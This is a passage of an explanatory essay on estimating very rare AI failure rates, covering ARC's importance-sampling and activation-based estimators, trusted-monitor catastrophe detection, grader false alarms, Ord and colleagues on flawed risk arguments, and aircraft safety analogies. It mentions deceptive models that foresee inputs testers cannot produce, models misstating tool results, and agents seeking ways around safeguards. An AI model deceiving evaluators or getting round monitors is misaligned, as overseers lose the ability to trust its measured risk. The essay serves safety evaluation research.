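| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
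| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did better at every size. These errors are also smaller than a developer could expect in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a developer wouldn't know.

With many more samples, quadratic logit decomposition became more accurate, but it levelled off before matching importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption, since more samples should have removed the other main source of error.

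They still prefer to develop methods based on activations, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the event. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. A method that needs no such inputs could help remove failures that the search misses.

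The events in these experiments were much simpler than the ones people worry about. A filter could easily block a single dangerous token, whereas a catastrophe would probably involve a long text or a series of actions.

### Beating sampling on random networks

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from the network's structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation behind the estimate might be as large as the network itself, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it.

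*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and, in the standard version, replaces negative results with zero. The researchers carried cumulants up to the fourth order from each layer to the next.

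ARC tested networks up to 256 units wide. At that width, and for the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method was also often slower than sampling in actual running time, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the software.

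The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, a network's final activation function output 1 for values above 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method had an error of under 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, where plain sampling with the same computation would almost always give an estimate of zero. The method continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.

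But these networks hadn't been trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) explains that the method starts from normal distributions and tracks the simplest departures from them. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important, and the method would miss those.

Estimating a probability from a network's internals is much harder for trained networks than for random ones. A random network with four hidden layers and a width of 256 has about 330,000 weights. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, includes a network with 432 parameters. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on that network or most of the other larger ones in the collection.

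Wilson Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues (2022) with using the method to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Fischer and colleagues used a simpler version that concentrated on means and covariances, and they weren't trying to estimate the probability of rare failures.

ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each training step, using some form of advice about which new departures to track. Nobody has yet shown that this works. In 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

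### What the method takes for granted

Even a perfect estimator would need a catastrophe detector, and ARC says it doesn't know how to build a suitable one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each proposed action. That system could have more time than the stronger model, and it could question that model, run experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

The detector doesn't have to catch every catastrophe. If it recognised only one in 1,000, the estimate would be 1,000 times too low, but it could still be higher for a deceptive model than for a harmless one. The plan fails if the detector can never recognise certain catastrophic actions and the model can identify them. It also fails if harmless models cause false alarms more often than deceptive models make mistakes. ARC has done little work on detection so far because it thinks the estimation problem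 is more likely to make the project fail.

A detector that asks questions and runs experiments also makes the calculation harder, because the estimate has to cover everything the detector does and every step the agent takes. The published experiments cover only one pass through a small network.

The method also needs an input distribution, and its estimate may be uninformative about inputs outside that distribution. ARC suggests adding noise to training inputs, or treating a team's whole procedure for finding failures as a distribution. A team might find no failures in 10,000 prompts even though its procedure would find one in a billion attempts, and a good estimator could measure that rate. But if a deceptive model can predict an input that the testers can't anticipate or produce, the estimate may not reflect the danger. ARC hopes eventually to include the model's own information about its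 future inputs, which is a separate unsolved problem.

Another objection is that estimating such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every network. ARC accepts this and aims only for estimates that use as much information as the training process did.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves only when its input satisfies 100 conditions, each of which rules out one of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no values. If the conditions are random, a reasonable estimate of the probability of misbehavior is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000, and making it doesn't require searching for an input that satisfies them all. If training selected conditions that many inputs satisfy, this estimate would be far too low. But selecting those conditions must have required information, and ARC hopes to use the same information to build the estimate alongside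 the model.

No published result applies to anything close to a frontier model. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that he can't analyse how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve simple random maths problems, and can only run it and count. He thinks good explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that they can be found without much more effort than training the model took.

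Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He considers the work worth pursuing because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI reaches that level. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the group will find out within 6 to 12 months.

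## When the estimate itself may be wrong

Suppose one of these methods puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the method worked, and the chance that it didn't work is probably much larger than one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

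P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The total probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. In one example, the reported probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. The total would still be about one in a million if the report called the disaster impossible, because the argument for that could be flawed too.

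A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes also never lead to a retraction.

Their main example is particle colliders. One safety analysis put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. It did turn out to have a gap. It relied on planets and stars having survived similar collisions in nature, but nobody would be around to notice if their own planet hadn't survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out.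 (Their corrected estimate was even lower, so a flawed argument doesn't have to mean danger.)

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the larger collider at CERN. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total risk, which depends almost entirely on how likely the estimate is to be flawed and what would follow if it were.

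Ord and colleagues accept that an ordinary risk estimate, if flawed, could just as easily be too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take such reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

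The corrected figure is easy to misuse when a system acts many times, because a flaw in the argument affects every use at once. Suppose the one in a billion is the chance per task, and a flaw would mean that the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Over a million tasks, a disaster has about a 0.1% chance if the argument is sound and is nearly certain if it is flawed, so the overall chance is about 0.2%. Treating each task as an independent one-in-a-million risk would give 63%. Testing can also help, even when it can't confirm the original estimate. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tasks are enough to rule out the 1 in 1,000 rate that a flaw would imply, although they are far too few to confirm one in a billion.

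### How an argument fails

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a fisherman.

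Estimates for AI systems can fail in all of these ways. Before anyone had discovered emergent misalignment, a forecast of the effects of fine-tuning on insecure code would have resembled Kelvin's. Anthropic's forecasts of rare answers assume that the highest scores follow a straight line and that the test prompts resemble real ones. The apparent slip in Anthropic's published derivation may affect only the write-up, but Ord and colleagues note similar slips in versions of the Brookhaven analysis and take them as a reminder that nobody's calculations are perfectly reliable.

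A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. The CERN safety case gives three arguments. Any black holes the collider makes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have captured charged ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

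Some methods of estimating how often an AI system misbehaves share a weakness. For example, importance sampling and extrapolation from a less safe variant both give wrong estimates if the original system can fail in a way that the variant doesn't. A calculation from the network's weights would be a better check on either estimate, if it could be done for a large model.

### Graders that err more often than the model

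Measurement is a more ordinary source of error. Suppose a model misbehaves in one answer in a million, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. In 100 million answers, there are 100 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the grader catches every real case, about 99% of its flags are false, and the flagged rate is 101 times the true rate.

In principle, the tester can correct for this. If f is the share of answers that the grader flags, s the share of real cases it catches and e the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the true rate is

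r = (f − e)/(s − e)

But the tester has to know e extremely precisely. In the example, f is 1.01 in 10,000. A tester who believes e is 0.99 in 10,000 calculates a true rate of two in a million, double the right answer, and one who believes e is 1.02 in 10,000 calculates a negative rate. Measuring e to within 1% takes about 10,000 false alarms, and therefore about 100 million answers already known to be harmless.

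Checking the flagged answers again is usually better. At five minutes each, 10,100 flags would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. If the reviewer wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, about ten remain alongside the 100 real cases. But the harmless answers that get flagged are the ones that look most like misbehaviour, so reviewers may do worse on them than on answers in general. If they confirm one false alarm in ten, 1,000 false cases remain alongside the 100 real ones. Using a second language model costs less, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

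Checking the flagged answers can't recover cases the grader missed. If the grader missed ten of the 100, a reviewer would have to read about ten million unflagged answers to find one. Testers can hide known cases among the answers to measure how many the grader catches, but this only tests for kinds of cases that someone already knows how to recognise.

False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. One false alarm in 10,000 would barely change the rate at which GPT-5.4 misstated tool results, about 200 per 100,000, but it would far exceed GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 for extremist content. False alarms can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. OpenAI runs the same grader on simulated and real conversations, so if most of the flags for a behaviour were false alarms, the two rates could agree closely even though neither measured the behaviour well. Some events avoid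 most of this problem because they leave a trace that a program can check. For example, it is much easier to establish whether an agent deleted a backup than whether it meant to deceive anyone.

### Small errors in the equations

Climate scientists and philosophers have had a long argument about what happens when a forecaster's model is slightly wrong. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate the problem with a pond of fish. A forecaster believes that the population density r, as a share of the maximum, changes each week according to

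r → 4r(1 − r)

The forecaster's rule differs slightly from the true one, and the two never disagree by more than 0.005 over a single week. Both are chaotic, so the forecaster starts from 1,024 closely spaced values instead of one and turns the results into probabilities. The probabilities from the two rules still overlap fairly well after four weeks but hardly at all after eight. When the researchers repeated this from 2,048 starting distributions, the forecaster's rule gave roughly the right probabilities at eight weeks in only about a quarter of cases.

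The four-week forecasts weren't safe to rely on either. Frigg and colleagues simulated 2,048 casinos that each started with £1 million and used the forecasts to set odds. The customers followed simple betting rules and had no information that the casinos lacked. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40.

The casino lost most on events to which its model wrongly assigned a very low probability. Frigg and colleagues found that it could survive by treating every event as having at least a 20% chance when it set odds. When the minimum was 5%, two of the nine customers still won. This remedy doesn't help someone trying to establish a risk of one in a million.

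Frigg and colleagues argue that the problem is widespread. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations doesn't change the overall pattern of its trajectories. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, so Frigg and colleagues want anyone who makes quantitative predictions with a nonlinear model to show that the model is structurally stable.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that you can't infer from instability in this sense how large the errors will be. One nearby model that behaves very differently is enough to make a model unstable, even if nearly all other small changes to it are harmless. They point out that astronomers predict the solar system very well even though it is structurally unstable. They also object that the pond example was built to fail. If the only requirement is a small difference over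 one step, you can add a little of any function you like, so you can find a nearby model that does almost anything. Climate modellers report that small changes to their models usually don't change the resulting climate much.

They accept that model error can dominate, and they conclude that people have to check each case. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy, the European weather model correctly predicted that it would hit New York, while the American one predicted that it would head out to sea. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides accept that the problem sometimes occurs and disagree mainly about how general it is. He adds that a qualitative difference can make a projection useless even when nobody can quantify the error. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail.

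The critics seem right that the pond doesn't show how often small errors ruin forecasts. It does show that a forecast can fail even when its error over one step is small, which matters for AI agents. A developer who runs the finished model is using the real system, so its weights introduce no such error. Errors come from what surrounds the model, such as the simulated tools and the choice of prompts. A simulated reply can look realistic but be slightly wrong, and over an agent's 500 steps, each reply affects what the agent does next. OpenAI's judge, which classifies continuations as real or simulated, doesn't directly measure how such differences affect the rate of rare actions.

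A behaviour rate is also easier to predict than a trajectory. In the pond, the two rules' probabilities began to look alike again after 16 weeks, when they resembled the long-run distribution. Frigg and colleagues warn that this needn't happen in other systems, and that the real climate has no fixed long-run distribution because it is changing. The same caution applies to a model whose users and instructions keep changing.

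### When the unlikely end dominates

When we are uncertain about a distribution, we should assign a higher probability to extreme values. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed, and we know its mean and standard deviation exactly. The chance of a value at least six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion. If we have only estimated both numbers from ten measurements, the chance that the next value is at least six estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is about one in 7,000, using a standard prior. With 100 measurements, it is about one in 50 million, which is still around 20 times higher than if we knew both numbers exactly.

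The economist Martin Weitzman made this effect central to the debate about climate policy. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that uncertainty about a system's structure fattens the tails of the forecast distribution, even after the forecaster has learned from the data. Catastrophic outcomes can then outweigh the effect of discounting, the usual practice of giving less weight to harm in the far future.

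Suppose each tenfold increase in harm is only one-fifth as likely as the one before. Each step up then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the previous step. If harm has no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman called a result of this kind the dismal theorem. Cost-benefit analysis can't be applied when the theorem holds (Nordhaus, 2010).

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

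Whether the expected loss is infinite doesn't matter much for AI. If harm in the example stops after six tenfold steps, the expected loss is finite, but the last step still accounts for about half of it. A developer who has measured the first three steps very accurately would know little about the total expected loss.

Weitzman's premise about uncertain tails does apply to AI. In the earlier forecast from ten near misses, the chance of a harmful answer on the worst prompt in 100,000 was 0.004, 0.02 or 0.29, depending on the shape of the tail. If all three shapes are equally likely, the average is about 0.1, and more than 90% of it comes from the heaviest tail. This average is five times the middle estimate, so reporting only the middle estimate would understate the risk. AI developers have an advantage over climate economists because they can narrow down the shape by collecting thousands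 of near misses instead of ten, but this won't help if the sample is missing the dangerous kind of prompt.

Another objection to reasoning about tiny probabilities is that it seems to rule out every action, since if any imaginable disaster counts, perhaps nobody should drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a version of the objection for AI and finds it irrelevant, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny. Those probabilities are judgements about AI as a whole, though. A small chance that the argument is flawed changes an estimate of 10% very little, but it matters when a developer claims that a particular system has a one-in-a-billion risk.

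### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers claim risks that small. According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), their failure analyses must show that the chance of losing the aircraft through any failure or combination of failures is one in a billion or less. Nobody can run a three-billion-hour test, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Some of it comes from analysing the design. Engineers list how each part could fail, work out what each failure would cause, and test the parts. For a new material, they test samples from many batches for strength, fatigue, corrosion and crack growth.

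Redundancy can make the estimated chance of total failure very small, even when each system is only modestly reliable. If each of three systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. As with the relief valves, a shared cause can make the real chance far higher. In 1989, an engine in the tail of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems.

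The third source is experience. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) describes how use, accidents and incidents have guided the refinement of these assessments over 70 years. The accident record also supports the claims. In The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, John Downer notes that the rate of accidents caused by technical failure implies that airliners' critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures. But in *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the practices behind this record transfer to other technologies much less easily than people assume.

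An AI developer has little of this evidence for the model itself. The weights come from training, and nobody can yet list the ways they could fail, as engineers can do for a hydraulic pump. Several monitors can provide redundancy, but they may miss the same actions. Records contain an enormous number of answers, but the record for any one design is short because companies replace their models every few months and fine-tuning can change behaviour far outside its subject.

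Developers can assess the safeguards around a model more easily than the model itself. A limit on bank transfers or a computer without a network connection is an ordinary engineered part, which they can analyse, test and keep unchanged when the model changes. If a claim of very low risk depends mainly on such parts, developers can support it with the same kinds of evidence used for aircraft. But unlike an aircraft part, an AI agent may look for ways around these safeguards, and the claim has to account for that.

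### What a tail estimate has to state

Someone who wants to use an estimate of a very small probability needs to know five things:

1. The event, including who or what decides whether it happened, and how often that judge is wrong.
2. The reference distribution. Changing only the wording of a request, or the program that generates the prompts, can change an estimate by orders of magnitude.
3. The dependence assumed between prompts, between steps and between agents, along with any condition that could affect all of them together.
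4. The range of probabilities in which someone has checked the method against plain sampling, and how far outside that range the estimate lies.
5. The chance that the method fails, and how likely the event would be if it did.

Angell and colleagues' estimate of five in a trillion shows why the last two items matter, because it is far too low to check by plain sampling. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the less safe variant behind the estimate did not produce a kind of failure, and that such failures would occur once in 100,000 answers. The expected rate is then about one in ten million, 20,000 times the published figure.

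The fifth item is the hardest to fill in, but it doesn't have to be a guess. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a method correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters, and having other people repeat the calculations. In Anthropic's headline test, 14% of the misuse forecasts missed the true risk by more than a factor of ten, which provides a starting point. A developer who extrapolates much further than that test did should expect to miss more often.
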